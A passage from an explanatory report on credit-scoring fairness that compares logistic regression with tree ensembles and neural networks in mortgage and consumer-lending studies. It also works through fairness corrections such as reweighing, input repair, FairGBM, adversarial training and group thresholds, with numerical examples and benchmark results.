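| | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, random forest | Rate, logistic regression | Rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
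| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

With the random forest, approvals rise for every group, and most for Black borrowers. The gap in denial rates between Black and white borrowers narrows from 12.6 points to 11.8, and the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.86 to 0.87. On these measures alone, the random forest would appear slightly fairer.

Approval rates can rise for every group because a more flexible model can distinguish some applicants from riskier ones who got the same estimate from a simpler model. If a logistic regression gives 100 applicants a 12% risk of default and the lender's limit is 10%, the lender denies them all. If a more flexible model gives 50 of them a risk of 6% and the other 50 a risk of 18%, the lender can approve half.

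The gap in interest rates between Black and white borrowers, by contrast, grows from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. On a $200,000 loan, a Black borrower would pay about $300 a year more than a white borrower, instead of $210. Rates also become more varied within each group, most of all among Black borrowers, where the standard deviation rises from 0.365 to 0.461 points.

Some of the increase in Black and Hispanic borrowers' average rate comes from borrowers whom only the random forest approves. They pay about 1 point above the market average but are arguably better off, since they would otherwise have had no loan. The gap also widens among borrowers whom both models approve, where the average rate rises from −0.04 to −0.03 for Black and Hispanic borrowers and falls from −0.10 to −0.12 for white and Asian borrowers.

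The simulation includes only people who received a mortgage, because the data contain no outcomes for people whom lenders denied. Its approval rates therefore don't describe ordinary applicants. The simulated lender turns away about a fifth of the Black borrowers in this group. The study is better evidence on how two models treat the same borrowers than on how many applicants either model would approve.

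### When estimates change but decisions don't

*Algorithmic fairness in credit scoring* (Bono, Croxson and Giles, 2021) seems to contradict Fuster and colleagues. The researchers, who worked at the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates consumer lending in Britain, used detailed credit files on 800,000 UK borrowers to simulate a switch from logistic regression to ensemble methods. The ensembles were more accurate overall. The researchers also compared groups defined by race, gender, health and deprivation. Accuracy and error rates already differed between some of these groups under logistic regression, and the switch neither worsened nor removed those differences.

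Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose a lender in the first invented example denies anyone with an estimated risk above 7%. The straight-line and flexible models both put only the low scorers above that threshold, so they deny the same people (10% of group A and 30% of group B) and every error rate is identical. But the flexible model lowers the estimated risk for 80% of group A and only 40% of group B. A study of winners and losers would therefore find a large change even though a study of error rates would find none.

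Which result matters more depends on how the lender uses the estimate. If it charges every borrower the same rate, a change in the estimate affects applicants only if it moves them across the approval threshold. If it prices by risk, as in Fuster and colleagues' simulation, every change affects what the borrower pays.

Comparisons of approval rates also depend on the risk threshold. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), by the American nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, compares logistic regression with gradient boosting for consumer credit. FinRegLab combined credit bureau files with data on money moving in and out of bank accounts, and checked the predictions against how borrowers performed on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. Gradient boosting with both kinds of data was the most predictive model, overall and for every subgroup. According to FinRegLab's summary, it also approved a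 larger share of applicants than the other models, overall and in most subgroups, at most of the risk thresholds tested, while approving relatively few people who later defaulted.

Gradient boosting with credit bureau data alone generally came second on both predictiveness and approvals, so changing the model family usually helped more than adding the bank data to a logistic regression. FinRegLab concludes that lenders could extend more credit without taking on more default risk. This could benefit many applicants without narrowing the gaps between groups. For example, if approvals rose from 60% to 70% in one group and from 40% to 45% in another, both groups would gain, but the gap would grow by 5 points.

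### What the new model replaces

The most favourable result for minority borrowers comes from a comparison with a weaker baseline. In *Credit Scores* (2024), Albanesi and Vamossy compared their own model with a widely used commercial credit score. They used about 26 million quarterly observations from the credit bureau Experian, covering 2006 to 2016. Their model combines a neural network with gradient boosting and uses 79 credit-report variables to predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. They trained it on one quarter at a time and tested it on data from two years later.

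The AUC rose from 0.856 for the credit score to 0.906 for the model, almost eight times the gain in Fuster and colleagues' study. The groups that the score served worst gained most:

| | Credit score | Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Black and Hispanic ZIP codes | 0.802 | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Other ZIP codes | 0.864 | 0.910 | 0.046 |
| Poorest fifth | 0.735 | 0.855 | 0.120 |
| Everyone else by income | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.041 |

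The gap between the two kinds of ZIP code fell by about half, from 0.062 to 0.029. Albanesi and Vamossy trace this to people with short credit histories, few types of loan or past missed payments, for whom the score works badly. They calculate that if residents of minority areas had credit histories as long and varied as other people's, the score's AUC for them would rise by 0.019, but the model's by only 0.004.

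Better ranking helped many people with low scores. The model moved 22% of those whom the score labelled subprime up to the next category. Of those it moved up, 17% defaulted, compared with 44% of all subprime consumers.

This appears to directly contradict Blattner and Nelson, who found that tree ensembles barely narrowed the AUC gap between groups. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the baseline. A commercial score differs from a new model in its inputs, the age of its training data and the constraints its makers impose, as well as in its model family. In Blattner and Nelson's data, replacing the commercial score with their own logistic regression produced about three-quarters of the total narrowing, and switching from that to a random forest produced the remaining quarter.

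The AUC is also high partly because some consumers were already in default. They made up about 18% of the consumers in Albanesi and Vamossy's data, and 85% of them were still in default a quarter later. Any decent model can rank them as risky, but few of them would be likely to get a mortgage, and ranking plausible mortgage applicants by risk is harder.

Albanesi and Vamossy ran something close to that test, and the result for minority borrowers changed sign. They ranked everyone by percentile under both methods; one percentile is about 5.5 credit-score points. In the full data, people in mostly Black and Hispanic ZIP codes rose by about 1 percentile relative to others. In a sample of 756,179 observations matched to HMDA data, which record each person's own race, Black and Hispanic borrowers fell by about 1 percentile relative to others. Those who didn't default also fell.

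The explanation in *Credit Scores* is that a mortgage improves someone's credit score by adding variety to their debts, but the new model gives variety less weight, so mortgage borrowers of every race drop in its ranking. The drop may be larger for minority borrowers because past housing discrimination made those who got a mortgage an unusually select group. This explanation is plausible, but the two samples also define minority status differently. Repeating the matched test with the ZIP-code measure would show whether the population or the definition reversed the result. Either way, the effect in the mortgage sample is in the same direction as the one Fuster and colleagues found.

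| Study | Borrowers | Baseline | Flexible model | Accuracy | Result for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuster and colleagues | US mortgages, 2009–2013 | Logistic regression with bins | Random forest | AUC 0.857 to 0.863 | Lower estimates for about 65% of white and Asian and 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers |
| Bono and colleagues | 800,000 UK borrowers | Logistic regression | Ensemble methods | Higher | Differences in accuracy and error rates neither worse nor better |
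| FinRegLab | US consumer accounts, 2018–2019 | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Higher | More approvals for most subgroups, with bank data added |
| *Credit Scores* | US credit files, 2006–2016 | Commercial credit score | Neural network with gradient boosting | AUC 0.856 to 0.906 | Gains in minority areas, but a relative loss for minority mortgage borrowers |

None of these studies shows how a neural network on its own compares with tree ensembles. The July 2026 preprint *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* tests logistic regression, gradient boosting and neural networks on the same 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. A sample of this size can reveal large differences between groups but not small ones. If the researchers tested on 30% of the applications and a protected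 group made up a tenth of them, the test set would contain only about 90 defaulters from that group. An estimate that the model denies 60% of these defaulters would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

### Comparing a default model with real lenders

A lender that adopts a flexible model may be replacing its loan officers' judgment and its existing software, as well as a logistic regression. In *Measuring Fairness in the US Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence on that change. They matched the confidential HMDA file to payment records for 39.3 million loans and trained a gradient boosting model, without using race, to predict whether a borrower would fall 90 days behind within two years. It had a higher AUC than two logistic regressions, one of them nonlinear, in every year they tested.

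They then ranked applicants from 2018 to 2022 by predicted risk and picked the safest, taking as many as lenders had approved. This keeps the overall denial rate fixed, which most of the other comparisons do not do. Black applicants made up a slightly smaller share of the model's picks than of the lenders' approvals, which suggests that a lender strictly following the model would approve somewhat fewer Black applicants. The share was even smaller when the model had race as an input.

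The race-blind model also underestimated how often Black borrowers defaulted. In the matched data, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers defaulted, and the recorded inputs explained only part of the difference. A model that triangulated race better would therefore predict default more accurately and give Black applicants higher risk estimates. Triangulation contributed only slightly to Fuster and colleagues' results, but a lender with richer data might see more of it.

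The ranking has a serious weakness, because the model was trained on granted loans and its estimates for people whom lenders denied are extrapolations. To compare decisions without relying on a model of default, Elzayn and colleagues looked for people who had applied for the same mortgage more than once. The file has no personal identifiers, so they used an algorithm to group nearly identical applications, and estimated that 92% of the groups each came from one person.

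Some of these people got one approval and one denial, which suggests that they were close to lenders' cutoffs for approval. Among them, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. That doesn't fit the idea that lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard. Lenders might have applied a slightly lower standard, or used default models that underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

A second test suggested the opposite. Among people who applied more than once, got a loan and repaid it, about half of white borrowers had been denied at least once, compared with more than two-thirds of Black borrowers, a difference of 17.4 percentage points. These rates are far above normal denial rates, probably because people often reapply after a denial, so they don't represent the wrongful-denial rates of all applicants.

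Among borrowers who later defaulted, about two-thirds of both groups had been denied at least once. A denial was therefore a sign of higher risk for white borrowers but hardly so for Black borrowers, because Black borrowers who repaid had been denied about as often as those who defaulted. This fits Blattner and Nelson's finding that lenders have noisier information about minority applicants.

The choice of model family can also affect how much discrimination an investigator measures. Elzayn and colleagues estimated the gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants with similar recorded characteristics. Their estimates varied with which characteristics they included and how flexibly they modelled them, and the largest was more than six times the smallest. More flexible models tended to produce smaller estimates, and a gradient boosting model produced the smallest. An investigator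 may mistake a curved relationship between finances and denial for unequal treatment when using a simple regression, or miss real discrimination when using a very flexible model with many inputs, because some inputs may act as proxies for race.

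## How fairness corrections work

Most of the comparisons so far used models trained only for accuracy and then measured the gaps between groups. A lender that finds a gap too wide can apply a fairness correction, which changes the training data, the quantity that training minimises, or the way risk estimates are turned into decisions. The choice affects which model families the lender can use and determines whether it needs applicants' race only to build the model or also to decide on their applications.

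In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants, 100 people in A and 200 in B would default. The original model denies 10.5% of A and 20% of B. Among creditworthy applicants, it denies 5% in A and 10% in B.

### Changing the training data

Reweighing makes some past loans count for more in training than others. Kamiran and Calders describe it as a way to remove discrimination without relabelling anyone. Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, gives the weight as an expected share divided by an observed one. For a loan from group $s$ with outcome $y$,

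$$w(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}.$$

The numerator is the share of the data that such loans would make up if group and outcome were unrelated. In the example, half the applicants belong to B and 15% of all applicants default, so defaulters from B would make up 7.5% of the data. They actually make up 10%, so each gets a weight of 0.075/0.10 = 0.75.

| | Loans | Weight | Weighted loans |
|---|---|---|---|
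| A, repaid | 900 | 0.944 | 850 |
| A, defaulted | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| B, repaid | 800 | 1.0625 | 850 |
| B, defaulted | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |

In the weighted data, both groups default at 15%. A model without race as an input can reflect this only through proxies for race. Suppose two kinds of application both have a true default risk of 10%, but one comes only from group A and the other only from group B. The weights raise the model's estimate for the first kind to 15% and lower its estimate for the second to 7.3%. Real proxies identify group membership imperfectly, so the weights also lower the estimate for an applicant from A whose file is typical of B, and raise it for an applicant from B whose file is typical of A.

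Reweighing works with almost any model family. In logistic regression and neural networks, the weight multiplies each loan's log loss. In a decision tree, it changes how much each loan counts towards a branch's default rate. If a method doesn't accept weights, the lender can duplicate and drop loans to match them. The lender needs to know the race of borrowers in the training data, but not of new applicants.

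The method equalizes default rates in the training data, but this doesn't guarantee equal denial rates. If applicants in B have more debt, and debt predicts default within each group, the model still learns that relationship and gives B higher estimates on average. The formula sets the weights once, with no check on the resulting gap in denial rates. Liang, Hsieh and Lee refine the weights by accounting for the other inputs as well as the sensitive one.

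A lender can instead repair the inputs, so that each has the same distribution in both groups. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, replace each value according to the applicant's rank within their own group. If $F_g(x)$ is the share of group $g$ with values up to $x$, the repaired value is

$$\bar x = F_*^{-1}\big(F_g(x)\big), \qquad F_*^{-1}(u) = \operatorname{median}_g F_g^{-1}(u).$$

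With two groups, the median is the midpoint. Suppose the applicant 30% of the way up each group's ranking has a credit score of 700 in group A and 640 in group B. Both get a repaired score of 670. The repair keeps applicants in the same order within each group, but if the 60-point difference reflected a real difference in risk, the model can no longer use it.

To limit that loss, Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial repair, $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda\bar x$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two scores become 685 and 655.

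Any model family can use repaired inputs, but flexible ones may still infer an applicant's group from them, because the method repairs each input separately. Suppose that after repair, half of each group has a high debt-to-income ratio and half of each group has a high loan-to-value ratio. If the two always occur together in group A and never in group B, a model can identify the group perfectly from both inputs together, but not from either one alone. An additive logistic regression can't use that pattern, whereas a tree ensemble or neural network can. The method also needs inputs that have an order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories. Loan type, which Lee and Floridi found to be a proxy for race, is an unordered category.

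*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) describes a repair that gives the inputs the same joint distribution in every group, so combinations of inputs would no longer reveal an applicant's group. But in both versions, the change to an applicant's data depends on the applicant's group. A lender would therefore need to know each new applicant's race, which US law doesn't let it use.

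### Adding a penalty to the loss

Corrections during training can act directly on the model's estimates. The simplest adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the difference between groups.

Ravichandran, Khurana and colleagues (2020), in *FairXGBoost*, built such a penalty for XGBoost at American Express. It treats group membership as a second label. Let $y$ be 1 for a default, let $s$ be 1 for the majority group and 0 for the minority, and let $\ell$ be the log loss. Training then minimises

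$$\sum_i \ell(y_i, p_i) + \mu \sum_i \ell(s_i, p_i).$$

The second sum pulls minority applicants' estimates towards 0 and majority applicants' estimates towards 1. For loans with identical inputs, a default rate of $r$ and a majority share of $m$, the best estimate becomes $(r + \mu m)/(1+\mu)$. With $\mu = 0.1$, a kind of application with a 10% risk gets an estimate of 18.2% if it comes only from the majority and 9.1% if it comes only from the minority. (The paper gives the penalty opposite signs in its objective and its gradient, and codes the groups in two opposite ways. Anyone who implements it should check that it moves minority applicants towards approval.)

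The lender needs applicants' race only to train the model. $\mu$ doesn't correspond to a gap in percentage points, so the lender has to train models at several values to see what gap each one produces. The penalty also doesn't depend on who repaid, so it targets approval rates rather than wrongful denials.

Distribution matching compares the groups' whole distributions of risk estimates. Merrill, Jones and colleagues, in *Improving Mortgage Underwriting and Pricing Outcomes for Protected Classes through Distribution Matching*, a collaboration between the fairness company FairPlay and the National Fair Housing Alliance, add a multiple of the Jensen–Shannon divergence to the usual loss. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of groups A and B whose estimates fall in range $k$, and $m_k$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

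$$\frac12\sum_k a_k \ln\frac{a_k}{m_k} + \frac12\sum_k b_k \ln\frac{b_k}{m_k}.$$

It is zero only when the distributions are identical, which means the groups have equal denial rates at every threshold. The lender can then change its threshold later and the rates will stay equal. Merrill and colleagues applied the method to neural networks with a hidden nonlinear layer and to linear ones, which amount to logistic regression. They matched the distributions of several racial groups to that of white borrowers, and women's to men's, in the same training run.

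The penalty depends on estimates, not outcomes, so it could also use applications that lenders declined, although the study had none. It can work with the probability that an applicant belongs to a group, which would help with the many HMDA records that don't give the applicant's race.

Matching the groups' estimates makes them inaccurate whenever the groups' true default rates differ. In the example, a perfect match would give both groups the same average estimate, perhaps 15%, although the true average is 10% for A and 20% for B. A lender that sets interest rates from those estimates would charge A too much for its risk and B too little.

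### Training under a constraint

With a constraint, the lender says how large a gap it will accept and looks for the most accurate model within that limit. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned this into a series of ordinary training runs with changing weights. (This is a different team from the Agarwal and colleagues who studied New York applications.)

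Suppose the lender wants B's denial rate $D_B$ to be no more than $\varepsilon$ above the overall denial rate $D$. The method looks for the model that minimises

$$\text{error} + \lambda\,(D_B - D - \varepsilon),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of breaking the limit. It starts with a low price, trains a model and measures the gap. If the gap is too wide, it raises the price and trains again. With two groups of equal size, a price of $\lambda$ adds $\lambda$ to the cost of denying anyone in B and subtracts it from the cost of denying anyone in A. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the costs are:

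| | Cost of denying | Cost of approving | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A, would default | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B, would repay | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B, would default | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

The difference between the two costs becomes the loan's weight, so any model family that accepts weights can use the method. The weights resemble those in reweighing, but they depend on the gap that the model produces. If $\lambda$ rises above 1, denying a defaulter in B has a higher cost than approving one, and the method in effect relabels that defaulter as someone to approve.

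The same approach covers equal denial rates, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It can't enforce predictive parity, because that measure depends only on the people a model denies, and that group changes when the model changes.

The result is usually a random mixture of models. For each application, the lender draws one of the trained models at random and follows its decision. If one model is 88% accurate with a gap of 8 points and another is 86% accurate with no gap, using each half the time gives 87% accuracy and a gap of 4 points, even if no single model achieves that combination. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, apart from errors due to limited data and computation, the mixture is the most accurate one that meets the constraint. The fairness guarantee is looser for smaller groups because the method measures their denial rates less precisely.

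A random decision is awkward in lending because, as *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) points out, a rejected applicant could apply again and get a different answer. The lender also has to store every model in the mixture, which *FIFA* (2022) notes is less feasible for very large models. The mixture gives only yes-or-no answers, so the lender can't adjust the threshold afterwards.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a grid search. The lender trains one model at each of a range of penalty weights and keeps the model it likes best. For equal denial rates, the grid has one dimension with two groups and three with four groups. Equalized odds with four groups would need six dimensions.

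A lender setting the limit should know that it applies to the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate. One group can be above the overall rate by the full limit while the other is below it by the same amount. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on fairness corrections, therefore warns that the gap between two groups can reach twice the limit. In the example, the original model denies 15.25% overall, and B's rate is 4.75 points above that and A's is 4.75 points below, so the gap between them is 9.5 points.

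### Constrained boosting

Repeated training is slow, so *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) builds the constraint into a single run of gradient boosting. This is difficult because boosting needs gradients, and a wrongful-denial rate rarely has a useful one. For example, lowering an applicant's estimated risk from 30% to 25% changes the rate only if the threshold lies between those values.

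The solution is a smooth stand-in for the count of wrongful denials. A creditworthy applicant whose estimated log-odds of default are $f$ contributes $\ln(1+e^f)$, which rises steadily with the estimate. The algorithm fits each new tree to reduce the log loss plus $\lambda$ times the gap in the stand-in. It then measures the gap in actual wrongful denials and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{gap} - \varepsilon)\big).$$

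The slope of $\ln(1+e^f)$ is the applicant's estimated risk, which is also the slope of the ordinary log loss for someone who repays. The constraint therefore gives creditworthy applicants more weight in the group with more wrongful denials and less weight in the other group. FairGBM amounts to reweighing with weights that are updated after every tree.

FairGBM produces ordinary risk estimates, needs applicants' race only during training and can apply the fairness constraint at a chosen operating point. In one application, that point was set so that the model could wrongly block at most 5% of legitimate customers. The method's theoretical guarantee covers a random mixture of the ensembles from different stages of training. A lender that uses only the finished ensemble loses that guarantee, although Cruz and colleagues say the results are often similar.

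### Adversarial training

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train a second model, the adversary, to predict the applicant's group from the first model's output. If even a good adversary can do no better than guess, the output carries no information about the group.

The kind of fairness enforced depends on the adversary's inputs and training data. Giving the adversary only the risk estimate enforces equal denial rates. Adding the true outcome enforces equalized odds, and training the adversary only on people who repaid enforces equal opportunity.

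Let $g$ be the gradient of the main model's loss and $h$ the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the main model's weights. Each step moves the weights against

$$g - \operatorname{proj}_h g - \alpha h.$$

The middle term removes any part of the step that would make the adversary more accurate. The last term makes the adversary less accurate, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly. The method applies directly to models that learn by gradient descent, such as logistic regression and neural networks. Other researchers have adapted the idea to boosted trees.

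The correction requires data on race during training, but the lender should keep race out of the model's inputs. In a toy example by Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training changed a logistic regression's weight on group membership from 0.7 to −0.6, and its weight on a correlated input from 0.7 to 0.6. The trained model subtracts the group's effect on the other input, so using it requires knowing each new applicant's group.

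The main difficulty with adversarial training is getting it to settle. It has to reach a saddle point, where the main model's loss is as low as it can be while the adversary's is as high as it can be, rather than the minimum used in normal training. Merrill and colleagues explain that ordinary methods can miss this point and then drift away from it unless learning slows down as they approach. Even when training settles, a weak adversary may fail to detect remaining information about race.

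### Changing decisions after training

The last option keeps the model unchanged and adjusts the approval thresholds by group. Hardt and colleagues' method works with any model that produces a risk estimate, and choosing the thresholds requires only aggregate figures on estimates, groups and outcomes. But the lender has to know each applicant's race to decide which threshold applies.

In the example, the lender can reach equal opportunity by relaxing group B's threshold until the model denies 40 of the group's 800 good applicants instead of 80. This also reduces denials among the group's 200 bad applicants from 120 to 75.

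| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but the lender denies | 45 | 80 | 40 |
| Would default, and the lender denies | 60 | 120 | 75 |
| Denial rate | 10.5% | 20% | 11.5% |
| Wrongful-denial rate | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of would-be defaulters denied | 60% | 60% | 37.5% |

The denial-rate gap falls from 9.5 points to 1, and overall accuracy falls only from 87.75% to 87.5%. (Part of the narrowing comes from denying fewer people, 220 instead of 305. To keep the total at 305, the lender would have to tighten A's threshold as well.)

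The change lowers accuracy only slightly because accuracy weights a lost customer and a default equally. The lender gains 40 good loans and 45 defaults. If $g$ is the profit on a good loan and $l$ is the loss on a default, the lender's profit changes by $40g - 45l$, which is negative unless $l$ is less than about $0.89g$.

The credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues implies that a default costs about 4.6 times the profit on a good loan. For Romanian consumer loans, Moldovan used a return of 0.34 and a loss of 0.9, so a default costs about 2.6 times the profit. The table gives amounts of money as multiples of the profit on one good loan.

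| Cost of a default | Gain from 40 good loans | Loss from 45 defaults | Net change | Change in total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 40 | 205 | −165 | −16% |
| 2.6 | 40 | 119 | −79 | −6% |

Neither ratio comes from US mortgages, where the cost of a default depends heavily on what the lender recovers by selling the house, so the size of the lender's loss is uncertain. But the lender clearly loses money on the 85 newly approved applicants, because 53% of them default, while the break-even risk is 18% under the first ratio and 27% under the second. The borrowers who default may also be worse off than if the lender had turned them down.

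Equalized odds would also require the lender to deny the same share of would-be defaulters in both groups. After the change, it denies 60% of them in A and 37.5% in B, and it can't deny more of B's without also denying more of B's good applicants. If it keeps B's new threshold, it has to make worse decisions in A on purpose. One way would be to follow the model for a random 59% of A's applicants, approve another 39% regardless of their scores and deny the remaining 2% regardless of theirs. Hardt and colleagues randomize less crudely, with two cutoffs in each group and random decisions for applicants who score between them.

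Some corrections made after training don't need the applicant's race. Hurlin and colleagues look for an input that contributes to the disparity and give it the same value for every applicant, without retraining the model. If that input were loan type, the lender could calculate every estimate as though the loan were conventional. This method suits a validation team that can't change the model. It can't remove the disparity that other proxies contribute, and it discards any information about risk that the input provided.

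### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

Relaxing B's threshold narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy. If no better model was available, the lender moved along the trade-off frontier. Moving the frontier itself means achieving a combination of gap and accuracy that wasn't possible before.

Suppose the lender obtains better information about group B, such as verified rent payments. Its new model denies 40 good applicants in B instead of 80 and still denies 120 of the bad ones. B's wrongful-denial rate falls to 5%, as it did with the new threshold, but accuracy rises to 89.75% and the lender takes on no extra defaults. The denial-rate gap falls to 5.5 points. The new model is better than the original on all these measures, but a lender that cares only about the denial-rate gap might still prefer the new threshold, which reduced the gap to 1 point.

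Group thresholds can't produce this kind of gain, because they leave the ranking within each group unchanged. If a logistic regression ranks a risky applicant in group B above a safe one, no threshold can approve the safe applicant and deny the risky one. Repairing the inputs can't add information either, and it usually removes some.

Corrections during training can change how a model ranks applicants, so they could in principle move the frontier between accuracy and fairness. A constraint only rules models out, so it can't improve on the most accurate model in a family. But when the gap between groups must be small, training with a constraint may produce a more accurate model than the lender could get by other means. If the original model had poor settings, retraining may improve both accuracy and fairness.

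| Correction | Model families | Race needed for each decision | Could move the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Any that accept weights | No | Only if the original fit was poor |
| Repairing inputs | Any | Yes | Unlikely, since it removes information |
| FairXGBoost penalty | Gradient boosting | No | Yes, by changing the ranking |
| Distribution matching | Neural networks, logistic regression | No | Yes, especially with data on declined applications |
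| Repeated reweighting under a constraint | Any that accept weights | No | Yes, by searching and mixing many models |
| FairGBM | Gradient boosting | No | Yes, by changing the ranking |
| Adversarial training | Mainly neural networks and logistic regression | No, if race is not an input | Yes, if training settles |
| Group thresholds | Any with a risk estimate | Yes | No |

How much a correction during training can improve on group thresholds depends on how accurate the original scores are. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score is as accurate as the inputs and race together allow, group thresholds give the best possible decisions under equal opportunity or equalized odds, so no correction during training could do better. If the score is nearly that accurate, the thresholds are nearly the best possible. Agarwal and colleagues, and Cruz and colleagues, object that thresholds can perform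 well below the best. This is compatible with the proof because real models are less accurate than it assumes and a US lender's model can't use race. For the same reason, Hardt and colleagues advise lenders to consider investing in better inputs and more data before they adjust thresholds.

A model's settings affect both its accuracy and its fairness gaps, so a carefully tuned correction may beat a carelessly tuned baseline even if the correction itself adds nothing. Cruz and colleagues guarded against this by training 100 models for each method, including plain boosting with no correction.

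## What corrections achieved in tests on credit data

In tests on credit data, corrections often closed most of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy or profit. The evidence that they would do as well on racial gaps in mortgages is weaker, because only one of the tests below used repayment records for US mortgages, and the company that built the models in that test sells fairness software. Some of the other results are misleading because the correction also changed how many people the model approved.

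### What a correction costs the lender

Researchers used to judge corrections almost entirely by accuracy. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, catalogued 22 corrections and found that only one, the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, had been evaluated by profit. They then compared eight corrections, including reweighing, input repair, adversarial training and group thresholds, on seven consumer-loan datasets, with age as the protected trait. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 307,511 loans, with default rates between 4% and 33%.

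Kozodoi and colleagues concluded that a lender can reduce disparity to a reasonable level at relatively low cost, and that corrections made during training balance profit and fairness well. But Moldovan reads their results as showing that strict fairness conditions cut profit and raise the risk of default.

They recommend equalized odds as the criterion for lending, because applicants can be hurt both by a wrongful denial and by a loan they can't repay. However, both they and Moldovan measure it by averaging two gaps in approval rates between groups, one among would-be defaulters and one among applicants who would repay, and these gaps can cancel out. Suppose a model approves 45% of group B's would-be defaulters and 40% of group A's, but 90% of B's applicants who would repay and 95% of A's. The gaps are +5 and −5 points, so the average is zero, although the model makes more mistakes of both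 kinds in group B. Noisier credit scores for one group could produce this pattern.

### Twelve corrections on Romanian loans

Moldovan's benchmark covers 12 corrections, most of them applied to logistic regression, on 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank. The protected group was applicants under 25, who made up 4% of applicants. Moldovan measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good applicants approved and the share of would-be defaulters denied, so a model that approves everyone scores 50%.

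The table gives the two groups' approximate approval rates under some of the corrections, calculated from the difference and ratio between the rates that Moldovan reports. "Reject option" changes decisions near the threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group. The last column assumes 1,000 applications for $1,000 each.

| Correction | Approved, 25 and over | Approved, under 25 | Balanced accuracy | Profit per dollar lent | Total profit |
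|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 77.6% | $0.321 | $225,000 |
| Reweighing | 70% | 57% | 76.4% | $0.319 | $221,000 |
| Reject option | about 63% | about 62% | 71.4% | $0.313 | about $200,000 |
| Adversarial training | 97% | 84% | 64.5% | $0.289 | $279,000 |
| Repeated reweighting under a constraint | 94% | 86% | 55.9% | $0.277 | $259,000 |
| Repairing inputs | 97% | 94% | 50.7% | $0.270 | $262,000 |

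Reweighing has the most convincing result. The reweighed model approved almost the same share of applicants as the uncorrected model, so the two are compared at nearly equal denial rates. Reweighing cut the approval gap from 59.1 points to 12.7 and lowered balanced accuracy by only 1.2 points.

The uncorrected gap in approvals was also much larger than the difference in risk. In the training data, the repayment rate of under-25s was about 20 points lower than that of older borrowers, but the model's approval rate for them was 59 points lower. Reweighing might reduce a racial gap less, because the bank's data include age, so a model can adjust for it directly, whereas a US lender's model could adjust for race only through proxies.

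The last two corrections in the table narrowed the gap mainly by approving nearly everyone. A model that approves every applicant automatically has equal denial rates and equal error rates across groups, whatever their default rates. This explains how the two corrections met all five fairness criteria, a result that surprised Moldovan because, according to the literature, such criteria conflict.

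Approving nearly everyone could be profitable for this lender. Moldovan concludes that every correction reduced profit on these loans, but the published figures only make sense as profit per dollar lent. Only 5.7% of borrowers defaulted, so with Moldovan's gain of 0.34 and loss of 0.9, approving everyone would earn 0.943 × 0.34 − 0.057 × 0.9 = 0.269 per dollar. Moldovan gives the same figure for a correction with a balanced accuracy of 50%, whereas the formula in the paper would give a loss of 0.56. Multiplying by the number of loans reverses the ranking, and adversarial training then earns 24% more than no correction.

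The uncorrected model was too strict. It denied about 300 of every 1,000 applicants, though only 57 of the 1,000 would default. Even if all 57 were among those denied, the default rate in that group would be 19%, well below the break-even risk of 27%. A higher threshold for denial would have raised profit and approved more young applicants without any fairness correction. These results can't show which correction is best, because the uncorrected model was so far from the frontier.

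The reject option produced nearly equal approval rates for the two age groups, but Moldovan's figures imply that it approved would-be defaulters under 25 about 28 percentage points more often than older ones. This difference matters if the aim is to help young borrowers.

Another pair of results is probably a mistake. For the Romanian loans, grid search and a method that adjusts decisions while keeping scores calibrated have identical numbers in every column. The text says the second method barely improved fairness, but by those numbers it nearly eliminated the gap.

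Moldovan also tested the corrections on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans. The reject option cut the approval gap from 25.6 points to 4.0 with almost no change in balanced accuracy, but profit per dollar lent fell from 0.157 to 0.119. Reweighing cut the gap only to 14.0 points and raised profit slightly, to 0.160. The dataset has only 190 borrowers under 25, so small differences between methods mean little.

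### Group thresholds against more elaborate methods

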